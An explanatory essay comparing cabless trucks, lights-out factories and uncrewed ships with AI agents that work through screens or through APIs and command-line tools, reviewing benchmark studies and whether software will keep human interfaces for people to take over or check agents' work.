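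The Humble Hauler is a flat, self-driving platform for shipping containers. It should travel about 320 kilometers on a charge at up to 90 kilometers an hour, according to IAA Transportation's *US Startup Humble Robotics Develops Autonomous Electric Truck Without a Cab* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Autonomous Start-Up Humble Announces Cabless Autonomous Electric Hauler* reports that Humble built its first prototype in less than six months and plans to begin at controlled sites before moving to public roads.

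Humble promises a vehicle 20 percent lighter than a traditional semi-truck, which could be worth a lot to some owners. Suppose an empty truck and trailer weigh 16 tonnes and the legal limit when loaded is 36 tonnes, leaving 20 tonnes for cargo. Cutting the empty weight by 20 percent frees another 3.2 tonnes, a gain of 16 percent. If the owner earns $40 a tonne and the truck makes 500 trips a year, the extra cargo brings in $64,000. But bulky cargo such as foam cushions fills the truck before it reaches the weight limit. If only a quarter of the loads are heavy enough to reach the limit, the extra cargo brings in $16,000.

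Voltempo, a British company, expects its truck to carry 18.6 tonnes, compared with an average of 16 tonnes for heavy trucks today, according to Fleetpoint's *Voltempo is developing a cab-less autonomous truck*. That is also a gain of about 16 percent, but only part of it comes from removing the cab. At 15.6 meters and 42 tonnes, the vehicle would exceed the current limits for trucks built in one piece, which IAA Transportation (2026) gives as 12 meters and 32 tonnes. Voltempo therefore needs permission for a larger truck as well as for a driverless one. It hopes to deliver the first trucks in mid-2028, according to AutoTechInsight's *Voltempo develops 15.6-meter-long cab-less autonomous heavy-duty truck*.

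All three designs are meant for existing roads, and Humble's carries ordinary containers, so people could take over the routes with other trucks if the automation failed. An ordinary tractor can also tow the Humble Hauler like a trailer, but a port with 100 Haulers and five tractors could move only five Haulers at a time.

### Why many driverless trucks keep the cab

Aurora, a US developer of self-driving systems, buys an existing model of tractor from International, and Roush, an engineering company, adds the sensors and computers. Roush is expected to deliver 20 trucks a week by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). International can spread the cost of developing and building the tractor over all its customers, most of whom employ drivers. A company that wants a cabless truck has to pay for a new design and find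 enough buyers to justify it.

A cab also helps when someone objects to driverless operation. Aurora began running trucks without drivers in May 2025. A couple of weeks later, the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer to return to the cab, and Aurora could comply because the truck had a seat for one. If the truck had been cabless, Aurora would have had to stop the service or find a different truck.

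Breakdowns are another reason to keep a cab. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull over when they have a problem and continue when they can. For a blown tire, the company sends someone to help, and on longer routes a roadside assistance specialist, who doesn't monitor the driving, sometimes rides in the back seat. If the automation fails and the truck still works, anyone with the right license and permission could presumably drive it to a workshop, whereas a cabless truck might need a tow.

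Regulation could favor either design. Einride received clearance from the US road safety regulator in 2026 to expand its driverless service, according to CCJ's *Einride expands autonomous EV truck operations in Texas with NHTSA approval* (2026), so US rules do not completely bar trucks without a cab. Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, but driverless freight there still depends on more detailed rules, Trans.info reports.

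The case for keeping the cab depends partly on how many trucks still have drivers. While most do, the cheapest trucks on the market come with cabs. If driverless trucks made up most sales, manufacturers could spread the cost of a cabless design over many buyers, and the extra cargo would matter more than compatibility with older trucks. Aurora's customers are already planning larger fleets. Hirschbach, for example, signed a preliminary agreement for 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries due to start in 2027. These trucks will be in service for years, so the cab is unlikely to disappear from driverless freight soon.

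### What remote operators can do

Public descriptions of Einride's service don't make clear whether its remote operators can steer. Knutsson writes that people will want to know how operators step in. Einride describes its teams as licensed experts who oversee the trucks through Saga, the company's AI-based operating system. If they can reach a truck only through Saga, they could neither see nor command it if Saga failed.

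A backup control room solves part of the problem. In October 2026 Airbus and its partners tested an uncrewed cargo helicopter that people could control from places far apart, according to Seapower Magazine's *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight Test* (2026). If a power cut closed one control room, another could take over. But a second room wouldn't help if the helicopter's own flight software failed.

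Remote operators can also redirect an aircraft without flying it. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) describes tests in Tennessee in which an automated Black Hawk landed by itself and changed its mission on remote instructions. This is useful if the destination suddenly becomes unsafe, but the person giving the instructions may have no way to land the helicopter by hand.

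People can control a vehicle fairly directly even if it has no seat. Many small drones come with a two-stick controller that lets a person steer continuously, although software keeps the drone stable. A mechanic's plug-in controller for a cabless truck would be enough to move it out of a traffic lane, but not to drive it across a state.

Driving a whole fleet remotely takes much more preparation than driving it from cabs. Suppose the automation fails on 200 trucks with cabs, but the steering and brakes still work. The owner needs 200 licensed drivers for each shift, and they can start as soon as they reach the trucks. To drive 200 cabless trucks remotely, the owner also needs 200 control stations and a reliable video link to every truck.

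### Mines, farms and ships

Mines are among the easiest places to remove the cab, because one company controls the roads and can keep the public out. In May 2025 the Chinese state power company Huaneng put 100 cabless electric haul trucks to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, far more than Einride has reported at any one site. Each Huaneng truck can carry about 90 tonnes. If their automation failed, the mine would need other trucks, and ordinary highway trucks carry far less.

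Caterpillar and Komatsu, two of the largest makers of mining trucks, have automated hundreds of trucks that still have cabs. An owner can automate a truck it already has, use it for years and put a driver back in when the work changes. Removing the cab can have benefits besides a longer cargo bed. In 2016, Komatsu showed a cabless haul truck that could drive equally well in either direction, so it wouldn't have to turn around to be loaded.

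Manufacturers have more reason to keep the seat in farm tractors. The self-driving tractor that John Deere introduced in 2022 has an ordinary cab. The farmer drives it to the field, climbs out and starts the automated work from a phone. The cab is useful every day because the farmer may have to drive on public roads between fields and do jobs that the software can't handle. Case IH showed a concept tractor without a cab in 2016. A farm with one large field and a tractor that does a single job would have less need for a cab.

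DARPA's experimental ship Defiant, which is about 55 meters long, has no crew accommodation because its designers planned for nobody ever to be aboard at sea. This let them leave out the bunks, kitchen, toilets and corridors, as well as the systems that keep a crew safe and comfortable. A crew might still bring the ship into port by remote control or from another vessel, but adding a steering position would not make it fit for a long voyage with people aboard.

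The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland entered service in 2022 with a crew and a bridge designed as a module that the owner could remove once the automation was ready. After the bridge is removed, the ship can return to crewed operation only if someone has stored the module and kept it in working order.

### Factories with the lights off

A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody on the production floor, so it doesn't need lighting there. The term can describe a whole plant, one hall or only the night shift. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has used robots to build other robots this way since 2001. Its plant reportedly runs for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. A FANUC executive said the company also turned off the heating and air conditioning.

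Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, which opened in 2024, has an announced capacity of 10 million phones a year, or about one every three seconds around the clock. People still maintain the equipment there. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that people at both companies also reprogram the machines when the process changes. Someone also has to design the products and decide what to do when a part doesn't meet its specification. The term "lights-out" therefore describes who is on the floor during normal production, not how many people the factory needs over a year.

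A factory's layout is harder to adapt for people than its lighting or heating. A technician can switch the lights on in a second, and warming a cold hall may take a few hours. If robots pass parts to each other through sealed enclosures, however, a worker may be able to open a panel and replace a motor but have no room to do the robot's job. Similarly, a storage grid in which robots run over the top of tightly stacked bins has no aisles for human pickers.

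Even a spacious phone factory would be difficult to run by hand at full output. Suppose the factory makes 10 million phones a year and each takes half an hour of manual work. That is 5 million hours, or 2,500 people working 2,000 hours a year. They would need benches, hand tools and a way to receive parts that now go straight into machines. With benches for 100 workers, the factory could make 400,000 phones a year. That is only 4 percent of its capacity, but it could be enough to supply spare phones for emergency services.

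Technicians still visit these plants, so the owners have to keep some lighting, aisles and safe exits. At present, "lights-out" usually means that people are not needed during production, and only some parts of the layout make it impossible for them to take over.

### How common these machines are

Nobody appears to publish a worldwide figure for the share of automated machines that have no place for a person, and any such figure would depend heavily on which machines were counted. The International Federation of Robotics reports that about 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in 2024. A robot arm has no driver's seat, but technicians can usually move one with a handheld control panel, and many arms stand where a person could do at least part of the work. Counting them all as having no place for a person would make the share look misleadingly large.

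The share of freight trucks built without cabs is hard to estimate, even roughly. Pulse 2.0's *Einride Targets 1,500-2,000 Trucks By 2028* puts Einride's whole fleet at about 250, including trucks with human drivers, but doesn't give the number without cabs. Einride, the company best known for cabless trucks, is growing mainly by adding trucks that people can drive. An order for 500 Tesla Semis, which have cabs, will bring its fleet to about 750. If 20 of the original 250 trucks had no cab, their share of the fleet would drop from 8 percent to less than 3 percent without Einride retiring any of them.

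Small drones are the clearest exception, since nearly all lack a cockpit and hundreds of thousands are registered in the United States alone. Known larger examples include 100 cabless trucks at one mine, a few at each Einride site, the experimental U-Hawk and Defiant, and some driverless taxis without steering wheels. Vehicles that keep a seat for an operator include hundreds of automated mining trucks, Aurora's planned fleet of 200 and the hundreds of Black Hawks in the Army's plans. These numbers are too incomplete to add up, and some are only plans, but they suggest that companies automating large vehicles still usually keep a seat.

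## Experiments comparing agents that use screens with agents that use code

A cab takes up some of a truck's cargo space, but the truck drives just as well with one. A screen might be a bigger handicap for an AI agent, which has to read every page and aim every click. If agents worked much better through code, their owners would have a reason to bypass the human interface even where it still exists.

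Differences between the two kinds of agent could come from the number of actions each needs. For example, an agent can book a meeting with a single call to the calendar's API. Using the screen, it might need nine actions: open the calendar, go to the right week, click an empty slot, type a title, correct the start time, correct the end time, add a guest, press the save button and check that the meeting appears.

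An agent that gets each action right 99 percent of the time and never notices its mistakes would fail about nine times in a hundred on the screen and about once in a hundred through the API. But mistakes on a screen are often visible, and an agent that notices and fixes nine out of ten of them would fail only about once in a hundred there too. If the API has no command for reserving a room, an agent limited to the API will fail every time it is asked to reserve one.

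### How well agents use screens

Agents have become much better at using screens. OSWorld-Verified is the revised version of a widely used test in which agents do short jobs on a real desktop. The best screen-only agent completed 56.0 percent of the tasks at the end of July 2025 and 86.0 percent a year later, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved the later score. Humans completed 72.4 percent, according to Walker's *OSWorld 2026*, but on the original version of the test.

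These scores reflect skill with typed commands as well as with a mouse. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about 15 percent of OSWorld's tasks need only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In another 30 percent, scripts and typed commands can replace much of the clicking. An agent that sees only the screen can presumably open a terminal and type in it. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10 percent of the tasks. If many of those errors remain, an agent that scores close to 90 percent can't raise its score much further.

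*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) checked the steps along the way as well as the final result, using more than 2,800 intermediate goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent by this measure, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. Typical mistakes still included misplaced clicks.

The tasks in OSWorld are also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, look up an employee detail in an earlier report, ask the user about an inconsistency, and react to an email that arrives while it is working. In June 2026, the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and scored 54.8 percent with partial credit.

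In these longer tasks, the agents handled clicking and other individual actions well. They failed mainly by losing track of instructions, missing information that arrived partway through, guessing instead of asking the user, and skipping the final check. An agent that used an API could make all of these mistakes too.

Newer models do much better than those researchers tested in June. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0. The earlier score to compare it with is 20.6 percent, or 54.8 percent if the new score includes credit for partly finished work.

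### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

An agent's high score on tasks done through a screen doesn't show whether it would do better with code. To find that out, researchers have to give both kinds of agent the same work under the same conditions, which is difficult. *ASIL* (2026) compares screenshots with structured data on 380 tasks, but only the agents with structured data received hints based on the success criteria, so part of any advantage they showed could have come from the hints.

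In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful comparison so far. They chose 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, including an audio editor, a spreadsheet, a 3D design program and a web browser. They rewrote the instructions to describe only the desired result, so the wording wouldn't favor either kind of agent. Both kinds started each task from the same point, and the same program checked their results.

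The screen agents could only look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents could make changes only through CLI-Anything, a project that wraps ordinary applications in text commands. They could not write their own programs or edit the saved files directly, though an agent in normal use often would.

| Model | Tasks completed by screen | Tasks completed by command line | Average time by screen | Average time by command line |
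|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | Not tested | 188 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

The best screen agent completed 260 tasks and the best command-line agent completed 212, even though the command-line agent ran on a newer and stronger model. When the same model did the work both ways, its success rate was 24 to 35 percentage points higher with the screen. The command line was faster in every case.

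The averages combine very different results for different kinds of work. On web tasks, the best screen agent completed 88 percent and the best command-line agent 35 percent. In a program for making games, the command-line agent completed all the tasks and the screen agent 84 percent. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a computer system, with labeled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing. Another task was to add four chapter labels to an audio file. The screen agents used the audio editor's ordinary menus, but the commands available to the command-line agents didn't reliably create the labels.

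Zhou and colleagues then examined 80 failures by command-line agents and 80 by screen agents. In 94 percent of the command-line failures, a command was missing or didn't work as described. In 61 percent of the screen failures, the agent got the sequence of operations wrong or stopped too soon, and in the rest it couldn't find or operate the right control.

To find out how much the missing commands mattered, the researchers measured how many of the checking program's requirements the existing commands could reliably satisfy, and found it was only 37.6 percent. They then had GPT-5.5 write or repair commands for the rest and ran the best command-line agent again. Its success rate rose from 48.2 to 69.3 percent (305 tasks), ten percentage points above the best screen agent.

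The 69.3 percent score can't be fairly compared with the 59.1 percent score, because the repairs were based on the test's own answer key. The agent still had to complete the tasks, and it failed almost a third of them, but it had been given exactly the commands it needed. Commands written without seeing the answer key would probably leave a few gaps. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the figure as an upper limit for this agent and don't claim that the new commands would work as well on other tasks.

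The screen agents received no comparable help, though they arguably needed less because developers had already built menus and buttons for nearly everything a person might want to do. In a separate experiment on 176 tasks, the researchers gave the best screen agent step-by-step directions through the menus. It worked about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 percent. Even with directions, the agent could still fail by clicking the wrong thing or losing its place.

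More commands didn't help on every kind of task. The command-line agent's success rate stayed at 35 percent on web tasks and fell from 47 to 42 percent on spreadsheet tasks. Still, the experiment suggests that agents perform better through code mainly after someone has built a nearly complete set of commands. Until then, the screen interface has an advantage because it is already complete, since people needed it to use the software.

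The models in this comparison are several generations old, and both kinds of agent have probably improved since. Better models alone are less likely to have fixed the shortage of commands, since a model can't use a command that doesn't exist.

### When both interfaces offer the same functions

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) avoided the problem of missing commands by building the software themselves. They entered one screen-using agent in four research competitions. In two, it had to find its way through a building, once by following written directions and once by talking to a guide. In the other two, it had to mark out objects in a 3D scan or a video. For each competition, they wrote a program that showed a picture of the scene and had buttons for actions such as moving, turning and selecting an object.

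They also offered the same functions as text commands and ran both versions on a sample of tasks from each competition, with the same model and inputs. All scores are out of 100, but each competition measures something different, so only the two scores within a row are comparable:

| Task set | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions through a building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finding a place with a guide's help | 67.4 | 63.4 |
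| Marking objects in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Marking objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Agents did slightly better with the screen in two cases and slightly worse in the other two, and the largest difference was four points. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that much of the gap between interfaces came from functions that only one of them had, because here both interfaces had the same functions.

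The result may not carry over to office work. Aggarwal and Welleck designed each screen for a single kind of task, with a handful of large, relevant controls, whereas an accounting program has hundreds of menus, many irrelevant to the job. All four tasks also depend on looking at a scene, so even the API agent had to interpret images and gained less from avoiding the screen than it would have when looking up an invoice. The comparison covers only success, and Aggarwal and Welleck expect that cost and speed may still differ.

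For office software, they cite their own earlier work on programming tasks, in which the gap between agents that used only the screen and agents that also had an API narrowed with successive Claude models. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 test by the company NeoCognition, as showing that the strongest agents now succeed at least as often through screens as through APIs. They give no scores or number of tasks for it, so it is hard to know how much weight it deserves. NeoCognition develops agents that learn to work in particular software environments, and its three founders earlier helped create a well-known dataset for agents that use websites, according to AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*. The founders know the subject well, but a company like this benefits if customers believe that agents can work with the customers' existing software.

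### Code made for programmers and code made for agents

Agents that work through code often use tools that software companies made for human programmers, such as software development kits (SDKs), which are collections of commands and documentation for writing programs that control an application. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, asked what makes such tools easier for agents to use. They compared different kinds of code, but none of their agents used a screen, so the results don't show whether code is better than clicking.

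Wu and colleagues first compared old and new releases of six applications, including the mapping program QGIS and the word processor LibreOffice Writer. They prepared 255 tasks and had agents attempt them with four releases of each application, keeping the model, the tasks and the checks the same. Both models they tested did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 percent with the oldest release to 65 percent with the newest.

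One task was to color a map by each country's economic output, using intervals of equal width. In the older version of QGIS, the agent had to define eleven ranges one by one through poorly documented commands, and it failed after 33 rounds. The newer version has a command that creates all the ranges from a single number. There, the same agent finished in 11 rounds and read about a twentieth as much text.

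The developers of QGIS hadn't made these changes for AI agents. Clear descriptions and commands that match what a user wants to achieve also help human programmers. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants people to be able to use the same tools as agents, though it helps programmers, not the clerks or mapmakers who use the screen.

In every release, an agent could often change something through the SDK without having an equally direct way to see the result. QGIS, for instance, has a command to set the angle of a map symbol but none to read it. On a screen, the rotated symbol would be visible. In a later test, Wu and colleagues told agents not to use any commands for reading results, and their success rate fell from 72.3 to 60.3 percent.

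The team then built a system that creates an agent-native interface automatically. It explores a running application, tries out the functions it finds, and keeps those whose effects remain after it saves and reopens the file. This takes 17 to 36 hours per application and requires no changes to the application. The system also records which sequences of commands agents often repeat and combines some of these sequences into single commands. Adding a map, legend, scale bar and title to a page in QGIS then takes one step instead of five.

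The researchers tested the new interfaces on 368 tasks in eight applications. These are the results with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Interface | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| SDK made for programmers | 68.5% | 84,400 |
| New interface, basic commands | 72.3% | 22,600 |
| New interface with bundled commands | 74.5% | 21,200 |

The new interface improved success by at most six points but cut token use by about three-quarters, and the basic commands produced nearly all of that reduction. Tokens are the small pieces of text or image data that a model processes. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an owner would have more reason to adopt the interface for the savings than for the better results.

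In the design program FreeCAD, agents did worse with the new interface, completing 77 percent of the tasks compared with 97 percent with the SDK. This was partly because the automatic process had rejected some functions it couldn't test. The overall percentages overstate how reliably agents completed tasks, since a task counted as completed if any one of three attempts succeeded. They can't be compared with the scores in *GUI vs. CLI*.

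Wu and colleagues also tested an interface from CLI-Anything, the project whose commands Zhou and colleagues had used. With it, agents completed only 17.4 percent of the tasks, and missing commands caused almost 99 percent of the failures. Because both teams traced the tool's poor results to missing commands, the command-line agents' low initial score of 48.2 percent more likely reflects one incomplete tool than a general weakness of working through commands.

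### What the screen costs

Agents that use screens usually take longer and process more data than agents that use code, even when they succeed equally often. In May 2026, articles such as AIToolly's *The 45x Cost Penalty* spread the claim that screen use costs 45 times as much as structured calls. The figure comes from Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Reflex makes a framework for building web applications, and its latest version can generate the structured calls automatically. The company therefore had a commercial interest in finding a large difference, though it published its code so that others could repeat the test.

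The test was a single task in a sample program for managing an online shop. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark the latest pending order as delivered. Claude Sonnet did this through the API in 8 calls and about 20 seconds. Using the screen, the same model at first accepted only one of four reviews, because the other three were further down the page and it never looked for them. Reflex then gave it 14 written instructions. With these it succeeded, but took an average of 53 steps and about 17 minutes.

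The factor of 45 is for tokens the model read, about 551,000 on the screen and 12,000 through the API. At illustrative prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the task would cost about $2.22 on the screen and 5 cents through the API. The actual difference in cost could be smaller, because AI companies often charge less for data a model has already processed, and Reflex counted all tokens equally.

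One task can't show how large the difference usually is. Reflex ran the screen version only three times, with one model and one browser-control tool, and token use still varied from about 407,000 to 751,000. The task also suits an API particularly well because it consists of looking up and changing database records. Across the 440 tasks in *GUI vs. CLI*, the same model took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long on the screen as on the command line. In Reflex's test, the screen version took about 50 times as long. The screen was slower in both, but a factor of 45 is probably close to the upper end of the range rather than typical.

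Reflex argues that better models won't close the gap, because the interface determines how many screens an agent has to go through. This is partly right, since even an agent that reads screens perfectly has to open page four of a list to read it. But it doesn't need a new screenshot after every click. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could send up to 16 mouse and keyboard actions before looking at the screen again. A better model might also have found the three missing reviews without written directions, as a careful employee would.

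Screen agents have become faster. In 2025, *OSWorld-Gold* reported that they often needed tens of minutes for tasks that take a person a few minutes, and that steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes for an average task in OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for its predecessor. The median task takes a person about 96 minutes. An employer who replaces an office worker with such an agent could save time without changing the software.

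Whether building an API pays off depends mainly on how often the task comes up. Suppose an API for the shop program costs $20,000 to build and saves $2.17 each time an agent does the task. The owner needs about 9,200 repetitions to recover the money, which takes two and a half years at ten a day but just over nine days at a thousand a day. If an AI system can build the API for $500, as automatic methods like the one Wu and colleagues developed might eventually allow, 230 repetitions are enough. If better models make screen use cheaper and cut the saving to 20 cents per task, the $20,000 API needs 100,000 repetitions to pay off.

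### Agents that use both

Outside experiments, an agent can use more than one interface. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which agents with APIs beat agents that only browsed websites, and agents with both did best. *Learn from Move* (2026) lists two later projects that also gained from combining screen actions with code. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also combines them on the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, using the mouse and keyboard for some steps and typed commands to inspect files and run scripts.

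The OSWorld-Verified results suggest that being able to run code helps agents modestly. In early August 2025, the best agent that could also run code scored 60.8 percent, about five points more than the best one that used only the screen. A year later, the scores were 90.2 and 86.0 percent. Different companies built these agents with different models, so something other than code may explain the gap. The scores also don't measure cost, which is where code seems to help most.

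An agent that uses both code and screens still needs the screen for whatever its commands don't cover. It might book a meeting with one command and open the calendar page only to reserve a room. If the calendar's developers later add a command for reserving rooms, the agent will no longer need the page, though the person who has the meeting may still want to look at it.

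## Whether software will keep a screen for people

People can keep using the calendar page even if agents stop opening it. Adding an interface for agents and removing the one for people are separate decisions, though talk of "agent-native" software often treats them as a single trend. Adding one can still lead to removing the other, if it leaves the page with so few users that the owner stops maintaining it.

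### The case for a separate interface

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have focused on fitting agents to websites and should also help fit websites to agents. A browser can give an agent a screenshot, which leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu, or the code behind the page, which can run to more than a million tokens. APIs usually offer fewer actions than the pages, and they can be less safe because an agent with a powerful API key may bypass the password prompt and two-factor check that a person would face.

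Lù and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of interface for agents, with common standards, limits on what agents can do and a way for people to pause an agent and change its instructions. A site might let agents do more than its API allows but less than a human visitor can. It could also make agents queue at busy times so that its pages stay fast for people. Both ideas assume that the site keeps its pages for people. If a bank's agent interface doesn't let agents close accounts, for example, customers need another place to do so. Lù and colleagues chose not to offer a prototype and don't discuss whether site owners would keep paying for both interfaces.

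Schultze, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) built a similar system, VOIX, which they describe in *Building the Web for Agents*. It adds two kinds of tag to a web page, one for actions an agent can take and one for information it may need. In their example, a person sees an ordinary to-do list with tasks to add and tick off, while an agent reads tags that describe the same actions. Sixteen developers built a range of working applications with VOIX in three days. But Schultze and colleagues note that when a product offers several ways to do the same things, keeping their features aligned makes development much more complex. A company could avoid that work by dropping one of them.

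### How a program gets a set of commands

CLI-Anything, whose commands agents used in two of the experiments described earlier, adds an agent interface without any help from the program's makers. Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, call the screen the wrong default for many agent tasks, and look for the part of a program that does the work underneath it. The 3D program Blender, for instance, has a scripting interface that can do much of what its menus do. The wrapper uses it in four steps:

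1. The agent types a command, such as one that adds a cube called "Body."
2. The wrapper checks the command and records the change in a text file that describes the scene.
3. When the agent wants a picture, the wrapper translates this file into a Blender script.
4. The wrapper starts the real Blender without opening a window, runs the script and checks that an image has appeared.

The wrapper is separate from Blender and changes nothing in it, so an artist can still open the program and work with the mouse. It can't replace Blender, because Blender has to produce the final image. The wrapper for the image editor GIMP also needs the original program, and stops with an error if GIMP isn't installed.

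Some programs, such as the card game *Slay the Spire II*, have no scripting interface to build on. The wrapper for this game is a small program that runs inside it, reads the cards and enemies directly, and offers the agent 24 actions. It carries out some of these actions by triggering the game's own on-screen buttons, so part of the wrapper would stop working if the game's makers removed those buttons.

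An artist who took over from an agent halfway through a Blender scene would have a small problem, because the agent's working copy is the wrapper's text file rather than a normal Blender file. The artist could run the generated script in Blender to rebuild the scene and continue by hand, but would have to know that the script exists. A wrapper that saved a normal Blender file after every change would make the handover much easier.

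Yang and colleagues' catalog listed 65 of these wrappers, along with 18 command-line tools from other developers. Agents made 87.8 percent of the calls to the catalog's software, and people made the rest. The approach has limits because some programs don't expose their inner workings and some creative decisions depend on how the result looks. Yang and colleagues want to keep the screen for people, and as a fallback for agents.

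### What companies have shipped

Most of the agent interfaces that companies released in 2025 and 2026 exist alongside an interface for people. MCP connectors are the most common kind. According to IDC's *The Agent Takeover* (2026), Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, began testing its own MCP connector in October 2025 and put a sales application inside ChatGPT that December. IDC, a market research firm, calls this hedging because Salesforce also sells its own agents. Other business software companies are leaving the agents to someone else and competing to be the system that any agent can call.

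Google released a command-line tool that covers Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Docs and most of its other office applications. It comes with more than 100 sets of instructions for agents, according to InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026). The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* reports that the documentation includes a guide for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Google says it built the tool for people as well as agents, and someone who knows the commands could use it without AI.

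In 2026 Salesforce went further and announced Headless 360, under the slogan "No Browser Required." "Headless" software can work without a screen of its own. Salesforce said in the headline that everything on its platform was now an API, an MCP tool or a command, but in the text it promised only the capabilities that agents need most. It has kept its screens, and says on its current product page, *Headless Toolkit*, that its browser pages "are not going away."

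Web pages may soon offer actions to agents too. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed a standard called WebMCP, which borrows ideas from MCP but is separate from it. Chrome is testing it on live sites, and Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests uses such as booking a trip with several stops or finding the right support form.

A site can offer these actions by annotating an ordinary form, which people can still see and fill in, or by registering code that need not match anything on the screen. By early August 2026, sites in Chrome's trial had registered code about 172 million times and annotated forms only about 20,000 times, a Google engineer reported in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by the web's main standards body. One busy page may account for many registrations, so the totals can't show how many sites take part, but they do show that developers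 strongly prefer the method that doesn't need a visible form.

The reviewers have not reached a verdict, but in October they warned that WebMCP could create a "web for agents," with sites that people can no longer use in the normal way. Chrome's guide, by contrast, describes actions that run visibly on the page, mainly with a person present. But while Chrome for Developers said in May that agents could not use WebMCP without an open tab or similar window, they may be able to according to the October version.

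| Product or standard | For agents | For people | Human interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | MCP server | Usual windows and menus | Kept |
| Programs wrapped by CLI-Anything | Commands | Original program | Kept |
| Google Workspace | Commands | Usual applications and the same commands | Kept |
| Salesforce | API, MCP tools and commands | Browser pages and cards in chat | Kept |
| WebMCP | Actions that a page declares | The page, perhaps without some of the actions | Kept, but could fall behind |
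| Moltbook | API for posting | Pages for reading | No button for posting |
| Parallel's web search | API that returns compact text | The same text | No ordinary results page |

### Products with no screen

Moltbook and Parallel's search come closest to having no human interface, but neither shuts people out completely. No one seems to have counted such products. Companies have long sold services that only programs can call, such as those for sending text messages or charging credit cards, but even these usually come with a web page for bills and settings. It is therefore common for a product's main function to be available only to programs, though products with no screen at all are probably rare.

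None of the established business applications described here has dropped its screen. This is weak evidence about the future, because companies publicize new interfaces but have little reason to announce that they have stopped improving an old one. A screen can also become incomplete without anyone removing it. If a company adds forty features over five years but adds buttons for only ten of them, the old screen still opens, but people can no longer do the whole job with it.

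The way companies charge for software could lead them to drop screens sooner. IDC asks how they should set prices when agents make most of the calls to the software and fewer people have accounts. Unlike the digits under a barcode, a screen needs work every time the product changes. Suppose an application's screens cost $400,000 a year to maintain and each person who uses them pays $600 a year. The screens cover their cost if at least 667 people would cancel without them. If the number of such people falls from 5,000 to 500, the screens bring in $300,000 a year and lose $100,000.

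### Screens for checking an agent's work

Many people in the software business expect software to keep screens so that people can supervise agents. metacircuits' *AI-first is API-first* (2026), a newsletter article for executives, recommends buying software that lets agents work through APIs and gives people screens to see what changed, approve it or reverse it. IDC reports that some large companies already work this way, with people reviewing results instead of carrying out each step. The article makes an exception for low-cost, routine work, which it predicts people will check only in bulk.

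If the agent became unavailable, a person with such a screen could read the history and perhaps undo the agent's last changes. They could do new work only if the screen also had controls for it. Suppose an agent enters expense claims and a clerk can only approve or reject them. Without the agent, the clerk would receive no new claims. If the screen also had a blank claim form, the clerk could enter claims by hand. Approving 200 claims at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, while entering them at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two full-time clerks could do in a working day.

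Adding a form to a review screen takes little work when the product is new, and the agent's developers may want one anyway for correcting mistakes. A buyer who wants people to be able to take over from the agent could ask for one. The newsletter's checklist covers whether people can verify the agent's work, but not whether they could do that work themselves.

### Screens made for one occasion

An AI system can also write a new interface whenever someone needs one. Salesforce's *The Future UI of AI Is All Around You* describes screens that an agent tailors to one person and discards after the task. They might have larger letters for someone with poor eyesight, use the person's native language, or start simple for a new employee and add more as that employee learns. Some people could then operate software they find hard to use today.

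This is the worst arrangement for a person whose agent has stopped working, because the agent also makes the screen. The software and its data might be undamaged, but only a programmer could still use them, as with the refund software that had only a chat assistant.

Salesforce acknowledges that it may become harder to find menus that teach new employees what a program can do and a shared screen that lets a team look at the same information. Colleagues who have never seen the same screen would also struggle to help each other by phone during an outage.

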